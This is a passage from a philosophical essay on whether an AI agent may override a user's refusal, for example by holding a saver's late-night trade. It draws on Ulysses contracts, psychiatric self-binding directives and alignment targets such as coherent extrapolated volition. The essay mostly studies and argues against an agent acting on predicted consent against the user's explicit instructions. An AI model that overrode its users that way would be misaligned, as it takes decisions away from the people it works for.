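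*Positive Alignment* draws a similar line between "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, and "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for them. The distinction is sound, but an agent that infers goals can blur it. Zhao and colleagues describe a student who gets an AI to do her homework although she wants to master the subject. Their system infers this wish from her computer use, and an agent can then reserve time for learning in her calendar. In a trial, the system observed 12 people for at least four days each, and they rated actions based on such inferences as better at meeting their underlying needs than the alternatives. These actions were proposals that participants could still turn down. If the agent had refused to help with the homework because of the same inference, it would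 have been enforcing the student's own goal without her authorisation.

Even when a user delegates a clear task, its scope can grow as the agent carries it out. To book one holiday, an agent may send passport details to a hotel, accept a cancellation fee and hand part of the task to another agent. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts and warn that one instruction can set off long chains of dependent actions. They add that without explicit limits on what an agent may do, nobody can reliably say when it has gone too far. Limits that a user can state in a sentence, such as a spending cap or a ban on contacting relatives, remove much of the need to guess what the user would agree to.

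### When an agent should ask

An agent could avoid most mistakes by asking the user about everything, but it would then be of little use. A user who must approve forty requests a day will probably stop reading them, so their approvals would be poor evidence of what they want.

Within a delegation, the agent can weigh the interruption against the risk. Let q be the probability that it has guessed correctly, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of interrupting the user. If asking would reliably prevent the mistake, the agent should ask when

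(1 − q)L > c.

With q at 95%, the agent should ask when a mistake would cost more than 20 times as much as the interruption. If an interruption costs the user 50 cents' worth of time and irritation, the agent should ask about any booking where a mistake would cost over $10. With q at 99%, that threshold rises to $50. A better predictor therefore lets the agent make more bookings without asking, but mistakes still add up. An agent that is right 95% of the time and makes 20 unapproved bookings a week will get about one of them wrong.

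The agent can use the formula to decide how to act on a permission it already has. If the user hasn't delegated the decision, the loss would have to include the wrong of spending their money without permission, which a better guess about what they want would not remove. The formula also doesn't apply once the user has answered, because there is nothing left to ask.

Predictions can also help people give actual consent. Earp and colleagues mention other writers' suggestion that a personalized predictor could draft an advance directive, which the person would correct and approve while still competent. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose a related plan for patients about to make a decision. After a first talk with the doctor, the patient explores the options at home with a language model, which helps turn vague values into specific priorities. The model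 then sends the doctor a report of the patient's questions and possible misunderstandings. The doctor discusses these with the patient before confirming consent.

An agent could do something similar by proposing what it may do without asking. After a month of bookings, it might tell the user that they always seem to accept refundable rooms under $200 and ask whether it can book these without checking. If the user agreed, the agent would have their actual permission instead of a prediction that they would agree. Users might still accept whatever the agent proposes, so the proposal should be short and specific, and the permission should be easy to revoke.

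### Alignment with an improved person

Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human aims or values, have had to decide whose wishes count and in what form. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for alignment. We can compare them by supposing that the saver is rested, has read the company's filings, knows the odds of a failed trial, and tells the agent not to hold the order.

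| What the AI aligns with | What it does with the saver's refusal to wait |
|---|---|
| Literal instructions | Places the order |
| Expressed intentions | Places the order, because the saver's meaning is clear |
| Revealed preferences | Places or holds it, depending on what the saver's past behaviour suggests |
| Informed preferences (what the saver would want if rational and informed) | Places it if "rational" only means reasoning well from the saver's own aims, but may hold it if "rational" means wanting what is worth wanting |
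| Well-being | Holds it if waiting would be better for the saver |
| Moral values | Places it if the relevant morality gives the saver the final say |

The refusal decides what the AI should do only if the target is instructions or expressed intentions. For the other targets, it is at most evidence about what the AI is aiming at. That does not make them all paternalistic, because a target does not determine how the AI pursues it. An AI that aims at well-being could give its advice and then place the order, but it would need a separate rule against going further than advice.

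Revealed preferences may seem to be a modest target because they come from what people actually do. But inferring them requires an assumption about how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model that AI researchers most often use, which gives the probability of a choice c as

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

Here E[U(c)] is how highly the person values the expected result of the choice, and β is how reliably they choose what they value. If the only options are to bet or to wait, the logarithm of the odds of betting equals

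β × (E[U(bet)] − E[U(wait)]).

Suppose the saver bets on 73% of such nights, so that this quantity is about 1. The record fits a saver who prefers betting by one unit and has a β of 1. It fits just as well if the saver prefers waiting by one unit and has a β of −1, meaning they reliably act against their own preferences. The usual model assumes that β is not negative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite research showing that favouring simpler explanations cannot rule out a negative β.

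A negative β would be an absurd description of most people, but it is roughly how someone who wants to stop a compulsive gambler sees the gambler's choices. Ten years of bets cannot show whether the saver loves risk or keeps failing to resist it. The saver's own explanation would be some of the best evidence, and an agent that overrides a refusal because of the betting record is discounting that explanation.

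The most ambitious proposal is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what people would want if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act only where most people, improved in these ways, would want the same thing. Yudkowsky meant the proposal for a superintelligence whose builders were already extremely confident that they could align it, not for a first attempt.

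Inferring what someone would want if they knew more can be ordinary helpfulness. Suppose a friend asks for orange juice and you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because they would want it if they knew, which is sensible unless they have said "orange juice or nothing". Imagining a person with more self-control is more contentious than imagining them with more knowledge, and Arbital concedes that it raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. The saver with more self-control would agree to wait if caution were in charge, but would place the order if the taste for risk were.

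Under coherent extrapolated volition, the actual saver's refusal has no direct authority, but the saver has some indirect protection because the AI would leave people alone where their improved wishes diverge. Nearly everyone would want the AI to prevent their extinction, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it would not interfere with those. Arbital's examples of unhelpful behavior also include giving a vegetarian pepperoni because she would enjoy the taste most. Retirement savings are a harder case because most people, on reflection, might want nobody to be able to lose a pension overnight, or might want everyone to control their own money. Either way, whether the AI respected the saver's refusal would depend on what other people's improved selves wanted.

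Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong foundation for alignment. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change over time and between contexts, so there may be no fixed set for an AI to satisfy. They propose that a general-purpose AI should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good human assistant who heard the saver's refusal would probably object once and then place the order, or openly decline to be involved. The weakness is that others could agree on a standard that includes compulsory overnight holds, which the saver never accepted. But a company applying that standard would at least have to defend it as a rule, and could not present it as the saver's own wish.

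### A predictor that is right 95% of the time

Even a very accurate predictor may not close the gap between hypothetical and real consent. Suppose a company tests its agent on thousands of decisions and finds that it correctly predicts 95% of its users' answers. The rested and informed saver refuses to wait, but the agent holds the order because it predicts that the saver would agree to a delay.

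The 95% may be a poor measure of an agent's ability to predict refusals. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 patients who considered whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after a stroke, and surrogates who predicted their choices. The surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and the surrogates predicted only one of the five refusals. They would have been right 97.5% of the time if they had answered yes for every patient. An agent whose users agree to most things can score just as well while being nearly useless at predicting when they won't.

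The company could fix this by testing refusals separately. Even if the agent is right about 95% of those too, a more basic problem remains. The saver has now answered, and if the agent was predicting that answer, it was wrong. To defend the prediction, the company has to say it was about the answer the saver would give if calmer or wiser. But the company measured the 95% against answers that users actually gave. It has no answers from calmer or wiser savers to check against, so it cannot know how often the agent is right about them.

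Even if the company could know, accuracy would solve only part of the problem. If 1,000 informed savers refuse to wait, and 950 of them would agree to wait if they were calmer and wiser, an agent that holds all 1,000 orders does something the other 50 would reject even then. If a better predictor picked out groups in which 99% would agree, that number would fall to 10 in every 1,000. In both cases the agent ignores the decision that all 1,000 people made. On Enoch's view, hypothetical consent cannot satisfy sovereignty, so better prediction brings the agent no closer to having their permission, just as predicting correctly that a patient would love his new nose did not give the surgeon permission to reshape it.

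An AI's ability to predict what a person wants does not give it the right to override her refusal. A defender might answer that people often judge their own wants poorly, and an agent with years of data could well make better forecasts, but a refusal expresses a choice rather than a prediction about what she would enjoy. If a diner orders the fish, a waiter who knows that she would prefer the lamb has a good reason to recommend it but no right to serve it instead. A hard paternalist can still hold that someone should override a refusal when the loss would be grave enough. That argument depends on how bad the loss would be and how likely the intervention is to prevent it, not on how accurately the AI predicts consent.

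An agent that predicts well does have reason to check a surprising answer. Suppose it expects 1,000 users to agree and is right about 950 of them, but 2% of those 950 say no by mistake, perhaps because they misread the question. Then 19 people refuse by accident and 50 refuse because they mean it. About 28% of the refusals are mistakes, which is a good reason to ask once more, in plainer words. If the error rate is the same the second time, fewer than 1% of those who refuse twice will have done so by accident. The agent should then believe the saver and place the order.

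## Ulysses contracts and the authority of an earlier decision

The saver's March instruction to hold large transfers after midnight is a Ulysses contract. An agent that holds tonight's order because of it is relying on consent the saver has already given, rather than predicting what the saver would agree to, but it is also going against the saver's current instruction to go ahead.

### Tying Odysseus to the mast

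In Samuel Butler's 1900 translation of Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus must sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. The goddess Circe has told him he may listen as long as nobody else does. He orders his men to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs to be freed. Then he stops their ears with wax. The Sirens promise that he will leave wiser as well as charmed. He signals to his men by frowning that they should let him go, but they row faster, and two of them tie him with stronger ropes. Once the ship is out of earshot, they take out the wax and untie him.

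In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) raises the question of how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Homer's crew can decide fairly easily. They cannot hear the song or any argument for going ashore, they would probably die too if they obeyed his signal to untie him, and he has told them exactly how to respond to his begging. The saver's agent, by contrast, can read every argument the saver makes and has no life of its own at risk.

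The social theorist Jon Elster gave the standard analysis of precommitment, or self-binding, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, people bind themselves when they carry out one decision now to make it more likely that they will carry out another later. The earlier act must set something going in the outside world, so Odysseus's ropes count but a private resolution to ignore the Sirens would not. Taking the earlier step must also be easier than resisting later without it. Elster saw self-binding as a resource for people who are imperfectly rational. Odysseus knows he is too weak to hear the song and sail on unaided, so he gets the same result indirectly by having himself tied to the mast.

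People can bind themselves in many ways without help. The economist Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, mentions people who put the alarm clock on the far side of the room. A Ulysses contract, however, involves another person, who must decide at the crucial moment whether to enforce the earlier decision.

### Ten now or fifteen tomorrow

Even a sane and well-informed person can want this kind of help. Many people have a present bias, meaning they give too much weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose someone halves the value of everything that is not immediate, and can choose between 10 units of money on day 10 and 15 on day 11.

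| When the person compares them | Value of 10 on day 10 | Value of 15 on day 11 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5 | 7.5 | Wait for the 15 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 7.5 | Take the 10 |

The person learns nothing new between day 1 and day 10. The preference reverses only because the smaller sum has become immediate.

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, model this by multiplying immediate costs and benefits by a number *b*. They distinguish naive people, who expect to stick to their plans, from sophisticated ones, who know they will be biased again. Suppose *b* is 2 and a report will take 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday, writing it at once feels like 2 units, so the naive person puts it off until Friday, when it should take 1.5. On Friday, writing it at once feels like 3, so they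 put it off again until Saturday and end up doing the most work. The sophisticated person foresees Friday's delay, compares 2 with 2.25 on Thursday, and writes the report then.

Even if the person perfectly predicts what they will do on day 10, they will still take the 10 instead of the 15 unless something removes that option or penalizes it. On day 1 they would give up as much as 2.5 units for such a device, which is the difference between 7.5 and 5.

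The model does not determine which day's preference should count. Schelling warns that people who think about such conflicts are not impartial, so siding with day 1, when the person ranks the two sums by size, may reflect bias. He himself sides with the person who set the alarm against the one who wants to stay in bed, but points out that he writes only when he is awake.

According to Schelling, Elster proposed treating one of the two "selves" as authentic because it typically plans ahead and tries to limit the other's options, while the other thinks only about the current episode. This works well for most smokers, but Schelling worries that the wrong self might act first. If the law enforced the limits one self places on the other, Mr Hyde could oblige Dr Jekyll to keep a supply of the drink that turns him into Hyde. Schelling also describes someone who pleads at night to die and is relieved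 at midday that nobody took the plea seriously. Both selves may be authentic, in which case a doctor cannot use authenticity to decide whose request to grant.

### An agreement that its beneficiary wants to cancel

Odysseus actually gave the order, so Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all does not apply to him. The saver exercised sovereignty over the money in March, so Enoch's claim that hypothetical consent cannot satisfy sovereignty does not apply either. The difficulty is that the saver is trying to exercise that sovereignty again tonight.

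Ordinary promises do not raise this problem. If you promise to repay a friend, you cannot cancel the debt by changing your mind, though your friend can release you from it. In a Ulysses contract, the crew promise to keep Odysseus tied up for his own benefit, so he seems to be the one who can release them from the promise. Schelling similarly argues that if the recipient of a promise can always release the person who made it, a smoker can release himself from a vow to quit whenever he wants a cigarette. He imagines a law that allows contracts without this power of release. A student parachutist could then agree that the instructor may, and must, push her out of the aeroplane if she cannot make herself jump.

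Whether enforcing a Ulysses contract is paternalistic depends on whether the original consent still holds. If the March instruction still stands, the agent has the saver's consent and is not being paternalistic. If tonight's message cancels it, the agent is interfering without consent, which is hard paternalism if the message is voluntary enough.

### When a refusal cancels earlier consent

People can usually take consent back. Dougherty, in *Fickle Consent* (2014), imagines Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and arranges for a friend to pierce his ear, but loses his nerve on the day. The friend knows that Alfred always does this at the last moment and will later say the piercing would have been fine. Even so, the friend must not pierce his ear.

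Dougherty argues that people are better off under a rule that lets them withdraw consent. He does not appeal to Alfred's autonomy, because he thinks that people rule themselves just as much when they follow a past decision as when they follow a present one. Making consent irrevocable would help a patient who wants an operation but gets cold feet. But it would also bind a man who, when deeply in love, told his boyfriend to enter his home whenever he liked, and who now regards him as an enemy. It is also easier to ask someone what they want now than to establish what they said last week in a bar. An agent that has the exact words of the March instruction avoids most of this memory problem, but the saver could still have made a mistake in March.

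Dougherty's rule protects only "well-formed" refusals, meaning those that people make in a suitable state of mind. If the Sirens' song drove Odysseus insane, his crew could ignore his pleas. Dougherty also finds it plausible that if a patient agrees to an operation without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop because of pain and fear, the surgeon may carry on.

The philosopher Andy Egan devised a much harder case. The song of his Subtle Sirens changes only what listeners want, without driving them mad, so Odysseus calmly and rationally decides that hearing more of it matters more than going home. He foresaw this change, it is temporary, and something outside him caused it. Dougherty thinks that Odysseus's present refusal still takes precedence over his earlier decision, and that the crew would effectively be kidnapping him. Most people he has asked disagree. At a philosophy conference,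 the audience voted 27 to 10 that the crew may keep Odysseus tied up.

If Dougherty is right, Ulysses contracts may make little difference to whether intervention is justified. A soft paternalist would hold Odysseus while he is insane even if he had given no order, though the order is useful evidence of what he wants. The order does not entitle anyone to hold him when he is calm and rational. A contract could be decisive only when a person's judgement is impaired, but not badly enough for others to overrule it without one.

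### Four arguments for psychiatric contracts

Some people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia are often in this position. *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) retells the story of Lucy, a successful microbiology professor with schizophrenia. When she has been well for long enough, she decides she no longer needs her medication and stops taking it. She becomes distrustful, hears voices, disappears and lives on the streets until the police arrest her. She recovers with treatment and goes back to work, and the cycle begins again.

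Standing and Lawlor call a patient "spiralling" when her symptoms are returning but prompt treatment may still prevent a relapse. Many spiralling patients pass a competence test, so doctors respect their refusals. Standing and Lawlor think doctors should instead follow the patient's contract unless there is enough evidence that she has genuinely changed her mind. They give four arguments, which they want readers to weigh together.

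They begin by claiming that competence comes in degrees. A patient may be competent when she refuses treatment, but less so than when she signed the contract. Doctors could follow the more competent decision, or they could require more competence than usual from a patient who wants to set her own contract aside. The first option would bind people too easily, because everyone thinks more clearly on some days than on others, and Monday's plans do not bind people on Tuesday just because they were thinking more clearly on Monday. The higher requirement is more promising because the patient has asked for it herself, whereas outsiders set the standard when Feinberg asks for a more voluntary choice because the risk is grave.

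Their "meaningful concerns" argument is that doctors should favour whichever decision best protects what gives the patient's life meaning. Lucy presumably cares a great deal about her research and her relationships, and a relapse threatens both. This is a good reason to think treatment would fit her deep commitments, which is what Enoch's concern for non-alienation is about, but it does not show that she has lost the right to decide.

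Standing and Lawlor also defend the contract as soft paternalism. Doctors may not know whether a patient has changed her mind or is spiralling, just as a bystander may not know whether a man realises that a bridge is unsafe. Standing and Lawlor argue that doctors can therefore treat her until she is stable, after which she is free to cancel the contract. They test this by imagining Ulysses on a ship with an autopilot, tied to a mast from which only a controller on shore can release him. He might well pass a competence test, because he could explain that everyone who has tried to reach the Sirens has died, that this does not prove it impossible, and that he cannot think of a better death. Standing and Lawlor think that the controller should still keep him tied to the mast, and that anyone who disagrees holds the radical position.

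Few readers would release him. But he has already answered the question that Feinberg's soft paternalist stops people to ask. To justify holding him any longer on soft paternalist grounds, the controller has to show that the song has made his choice insufficiently voluntary, even though he is competent. That is plausible for a magic song, and for many early symptoms of mania. Blocking a voluntary choice is still hard paternalism, even for an hour. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*. They think that "self-paternalism" sounds attractive, but that staff who enforce such a contract would probably be overriding an autonomous decision.

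The last argument answers doctors who would rather do nothing than treat someone by force, on the grounds that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it. Standing and Lawlor accept the general claim but think it has exceptions. For example, a father who deliberately lets his baby starve is no better than one who smothers her. Doctors have a duty of care, a deteriorating patient depends on them, and she wrote the contract because she foresaw this situation, so ignoring it may be neglect. Standing and Lawlor concede that this would leave doctors with two equally bad options, and they rely on their other arguments to decide between them.

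### The canyon swing

Sun denies that a contract can preserve consent after someone has withdrawn it, at least when the consent concerns that person's body. Her main example is a video that went viral in 2013. A woman named Jessica stands on a cliff, about to swing into a canyon on a rope. She is terrified, says that she no longer wants to jump, and begs her boyfriend, Clayton, not to push her. He assures her that he won't, then pushes her and laughs. Jessica later said in an interview that she had told him earlier that day, "If I can't jump, you need to push me", and that she was glad he had done it.

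Sun thinks that Clayton still seriously wronged Jessica. Her gladness does not excuse him, just as the patient's delight with his new nose did not excuse the surgeon. Sun gives two arguments that the earlier instruction does not excuse him either.

Sun's argument from informed consent is that people cannot know enough to make their consent irrevocable. Shoppers check a sweater more carefully if the shop will not take it back, and consent that one cannot withdraw also requires more information. Jessica could watch dozens of videos and learn everything about canyon swinging and still not know how she would feel at the edge. Sun compares this to trying on a dress and agreeing to wear it, unaltered, in a year. You may know all about the dress, but you do not know what your body and taste will be like by then. Jessica's consent was therefore valid only until she withdrew it.

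People who have been through the same thing many times can largely answer this objection. After several relapses, Lucy knows much better than Jessica did what she will feel and say. Standing and Lawlor would offer contracts only to people who have relapsed before. The saver may remember a dozen late-night orders. Sun's argument is most effective against first-time commitments and those that last for many years.

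Sun's argument from bodily integrity applies even to people who know exactly what to expect. She describes bodily integrity as the point where a person's subjective experience meets the rest of the world. Respect for autonomy gives priority to what people endorse when they are calm, but bodily integrity concerns how they experience their bodies at a given moment. A terrified woman has that experience even if she is thinking badly. Sun concludes that people lack the authority to take away their future selves' ability to protect their bodies by refusing. She thinks bodily integrity also explains why young children and people with dementia should keep some control over what others do to their bodies, even if they cannot make autonomous choices.

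Sun therefore disagrees with Dougherty about the patient who begs the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks that pain and fear make the refusal ill-formed, whereas Sun counts them as legitimate reasons to refuse, which people tend to underestimate when calm. If a woman agrees to sex knowing that she will be afraid, then refuses out of fear, a partner who continues commits rape, and the more frightened she is, the worse it seems. Schelling, by contrast, expects the surgeons in a similar operation to carry on, and can even imagine them restraining the patient's head so that he cannot ask them to stop. The benefit to the patient probably explains some of this difference. An operation may save his life, and if that is why the surgeons are permitted to continue, his earlier consent does less to justify it than it seems to.

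Sun's conclusion covers only high-stakes consent about the body, so it does not protect the saver's order. She also accepts that others may sometimes override a refusal. In one of her examples, a woman tells her family that if she is ever on the brink of suicide, she wants medical help, even if they have to commit her to hospital against her will. When she reaches that point, she begs them not to commit her. Sun thinks the family are right to do so, all things considered, but that they still infringe her bodily integrity and that their guilt is appropriate.

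Standing and Lawlor would presumably commit her too, but they would see the family as honouring her decision rather than overriding it. This can affect how the family behave, because relatives who believe they are overriding a refusal have more reason to use as little force as possible and to apologise afterwards. The two views are more likely to lead to different decisions about a spiralling patient who is competent and not yet in danger, because the harm that could outweigh her refusal is less certain and further away.

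### The Russian nobleman

Jessica and Lucy bind themselves because they expect fear or illness to affect their judgement. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a man who instead expects his values to change. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and asks her to promise never to agree, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. Later his ideals fade, and he asks her to revoke the document.

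Parfit contrasts the Russian with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, however much he begs. The friend may refuse because addiction clouds judgement. Parfit thinks that extreme pain and stress can do the same, as can extraordinary temptation like that of Odysseus. But the Russian's judgement is not clouded, and most people believe that someone with a clear mind can always release others from promises made to him. Parfit suggests that if the wife shares this belief, she can consider herself bound only if she regards the young man she married as a different self from her husband. The young man no longer exists, so he cannot release her, just as the dead cannot release us from our promises to them.

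Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that this reasoning also undermines the document. If the older man is too different to release his wife from her promise, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. If he is still the same man, he can release her. Saying that he is only partly the same does not help, because he would then keep some of his power to release her. Beck adds that the wife may have changed just as much in twenty years, in which case her promise and her marriage vows may no longer bind her.

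A foreseen change of values is therefore a much weaker basis for a Ulysses contract than a foreseen loss of reason. Someone who expects to become ill asks others to protect the decisions they make when well, whereas the Russian asks his wife to stop a sane man from acting on values he has come to hold. Perhaps the peasants should have the land, but then the wife's best reason for refusing her husband is their claim to it, not his younger self's authority over his older self.

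### Telling a lapse from a change of mind

An honest intervener can often recognise a loss of reason when there is evidence of it besides the refusal. Lucy, for example, also hears voices and distrusts people. Standing and Lawlor add that it matters how a person tries to leave the contract. If a patient named Jack makes an appointment and explains that he no longer wants doctors to treat him against his wishes, he seems to have genuinely changed his mind. That seems much less likely if the police have arrested him, a friend reports that he has stopped taking his medication, and he insists that he is fine. Standing and Lawlor would then ask whether Jack has rationally reconsidered his earlier plan. This test, which they take from the philosopher Ryan Spellecy, concerns how Jack reached his decision, not whether the decision is good.

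Calm people are harder to assess. A listener enchanted by the Subtle Sirens may reason as well as the Russian, and neither need be mistaken about any fact. But the song has changed the listener's values suddenly and temporarily, whereas the Russian's values faded over the years. Odysseus's crew could know this only because of Circe's warning. Without that kind of knowledge, an intervener probably cannot tell whether a calm person's unfamiliar values result from a temporary influence or a gradual change. Even a sudden change may be genuine, as religious conversions sometimes are.

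Present bias differs from a loss of reason or a change of values, and asking about a later choice can help identify it. On day 10, the person wants the 10 immediately. But if asked then to choose between 10 on day 40 and 15 on day 41, they will still prefer to wait, because both sums are distant again. A person who no longer thought the extra 5 was worth a day's wait would take the 10 in both cases. Similarly, the agent could ask the saver at 1:30 a.m. whether to keep the midnight rule next month. A saver who says "yes, but not tonight" probably still agrees with the March instruction in general. One who wants to abolish the rule may have changed their mind, or may just be saying so to get the order placed.

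There can also be good reasons for an exception. Schelling imagines someone who has arranged to pay a penalty if anyone sees him smoking, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. He has changed his mind because of something he learned after making the arrangement, not because he gave in to temptation. Similarly, if the saver needed to send $60,000 before morning for a relative's emergency operation, the midnight rule would block a payment that the saver probably didn't have in mind when setting the rule. The agent should therefore ask what has changed since March.

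A bet on a drug trial is much more like what the saver was guarding against. If nothing relevant has changed and the saver wants to keep the rule for every other night, the agent has good evidence that the bet is a lapse. That evidence is not enough to show that the agent may hold the order. Alfred's friend knew that Alfred's loss of nerve was a lapse, but on Dougherty's view the friend must still leave his ear alone.

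## Self-binding in practice and AI as its enforcer

*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) uses the case of P, a 48-year-old former electrician with bipolar disorder, to design a self-binding directive. This is a Ulysses contract in which someone consents in advance to psychiatric treatment or admission that they expect to refuse when ill. P has been in hospital about twenty times and thinks doctors have usually detained him too late. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. He hates compulsory treatment, but for three years, whenever he is well, he has asked doctors to admit him by force at the first signs of the next episode, before the damage is done.

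### From drafting to treatment

Under their model, P's directive would work as follows:

1. While well, P writes it with a clinician who knows his history. He must have decision-making capacity, meaning that he can understand, weigh and communicate this decision, and nobody may pressure him.
2. He lists the behaviours that usually begin an episode. His include fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions.
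3. When these behaviours appear, his doctors offer him the treatment named in the directive.
4. If he refuses, assessors immediately examine whether he still has the capacity to decide about treatment, using the directive as evidence.
5. If he lacks capacity, doctors may detain and treat him as the directive recommends, unless new clinical information justifies a change. A tribunal or court oversees this.
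6. If he has capacity, he may refuse the treatment, and may also revise or cancel the directive.

The warning signs therefore trigger an assessment, not treatment, so P keeps the final say for as long as he can decide, which a soft paternalist can accept. The directive also helps assessors recognise an episode they could easily miss, because people in a manic episode often reason fluently but cannot see that they are ill or apply what they know to themselves. A doctor who meets P for twenty minutes may find him talkative and well informed, and would not know that he discusses philosophy this fast only when an episode is starting.

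But P wants more than the model allows. He asks for compulsory admission "even if I seem to still have some control", whereas Gergel and Owen would let him go home if that control is real. They cite a study in which 97% of people admitted with mania had impaired capacity, but those people were already ill enough to be in hospital, and P wants doctors to act sooner. Gergel and Owen partly accommodate him by letting assessors consider his own account of his illness when they set the threshold. That is reasonable if assessors treat the listed behaviours as evidence of lost capacity, but if they treated them as its definition, they could detain a man for planning a trip even though he fully understood his situation.

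### Binding someone who can still decide

Other writers defend contracts that would hold even against a competent change of mind. Bielby (2014), in *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment*, thinks there are compelling reasons to take them seriously, and proposes that the patient share some legal powers with a trusted person who helps create and carry out the arrangement. However, an English judge ruled in 2003 that any condition that purports to make an advance directive irrevocable is void, and Bielby infers that the courts would consider these contracts unlawful too.

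Lundahl and colleagues argue against such contracts for people with borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves rapid emotional changes and impulsive self-harm. Some patients who come to psychiatric emergency units in Stockholm agree to enter hospital only if doctors detain them, because they fear they will give in to suicidal impulses. The Swedish Mental Health Act does not provide for this, but some doctors do it anyway.

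Unlike most people in a manic episode, these patients usually keep their capacity to make decisions during a crisis. It is also doubtful that detention helps them. Lundahl and colleagues found no evidence that hospital admission prevents suicide in this group, and clinical guidelines advise against stays of more than a few days. Detaining these patients as a precaution may even harm them, by keeping them from learning to manage a crisis themselves and teaching them that threatening suicide is how to get help.

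Lundahl and colleagues dispute the possible reply that the patient's authentic self wants protection. They argue that being destructive doesn't make a desire any less a person's own, and they suspect that people call the safer desire authentic because they prefer its consequences.

Better evidence could weaken the objection about benefit, since nobody knows whether a single night's detention has these bad effects. The objection about capacity would remain, but it applies only once the patient asks to leave, because until then she and the doctor want the same thing.

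### Dutch law

The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008 and updated them in 2020, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023). Gergel and Owen describe a directive under the older rules that authorised six weeks of compulsory admission for a woman with bipolar disorder if two of eight warning signs appeared. The signs included unusual spending, buying presents and inviting people to dinner. Healthy people do all of these things, and nobody had to check whether she could still decide for herself before she was treated.

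The current Dutch law is the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), or Compulsory Mental Health Care Act. A leaflet from the mental-health provider GGZ Oost Brabant explains that the person must be at least 16 and must write the directive with the clinician responsible for their care. An independent expert must confirm that the person understands the directive and its consequences. Compulsory care still requires court authorisation, even with a directive. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* concludes that Dutch rules meant to strengthen patients' autonomy also create more bureaucracy for them. This is a particular problem for directives, because their purpose is to get treatment started early.

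The Dutch government's draft bill, *wijziging van de Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, would create a separate procedure. The clinician would have to believe both that the circumstances in the directive have arisen and that the person meets the general criteria for compulsory care. A psychiatrist would then report on the person's current health, whether their disorder is leading to serious harm, and whether the circumstances described in the directive are present. The article that lists these points does not mention capacity. A public prosecutor would apply to the court, and the clinician could then begin treatment before the judge ruled, using only the kinds of care proposed in the application.

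### What people with bipolar disorder want

In 2017, 932 people with bipolar disorder completed a survey sent to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) reports that 88% wanted to plan their care before losing capacity but that 64% had not done so. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses respondents' views on self-binding and the reasons that 565 of them gave.

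| View of self-binding | All 932 respondents | The 565 who gave usable reasons | Main reasons within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 77% | 82% | Illness distorts their thinking (89%) |
| Ambivalent | 13% | 7% | Practical doubts about writing and using a directive (97%) |
| Against | 10% | 12% | Practical doubts (51%), thinking when ill can be valid (40%), harm to rights or autonomy (40%) |

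Most supporters described a clear change from sound to distorted thinking when they became ill, and wanted others to follow the decisions they had made when well. One already allowed staff to detain them if necessary and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." One opponent enjoyed being manic, felt productive and expected psychiatrists to press for treatment anyway. Others feared that a directive would go out of date or that a controlling family would misuse it.

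These figures probably overstate support for compulsory treatment. Only 5.6% of the mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Respondents then had to say whether others should respect a care plan that the person no longer agrees with during an episode, and the question didn't mention force. Someone could say yes while thinking mainly of a plan to refuse a particular drug. Many supporters still knew what they might be agreeing to. A third of those who gave reasons had been detained, and Hindley and colleagues found more interest in self-binding among people who had received compulsory treatment.

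Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) spoke to 22 people in Germany for *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*: six with bipolar disorder, six relatives, five professionals and five researchers. The study was neither designed nor large enough to estimate what share of each group supported or opposed the directives. Participants generally saw more opportunities than risks. They hoped that earlier hospital admission would prevent debts, damaged relationships and shame, and perhaps shorten the stay. People with bipolar disorder and relatives tended to see early admission as help, even when involuntary, but were more critical of forced medication.

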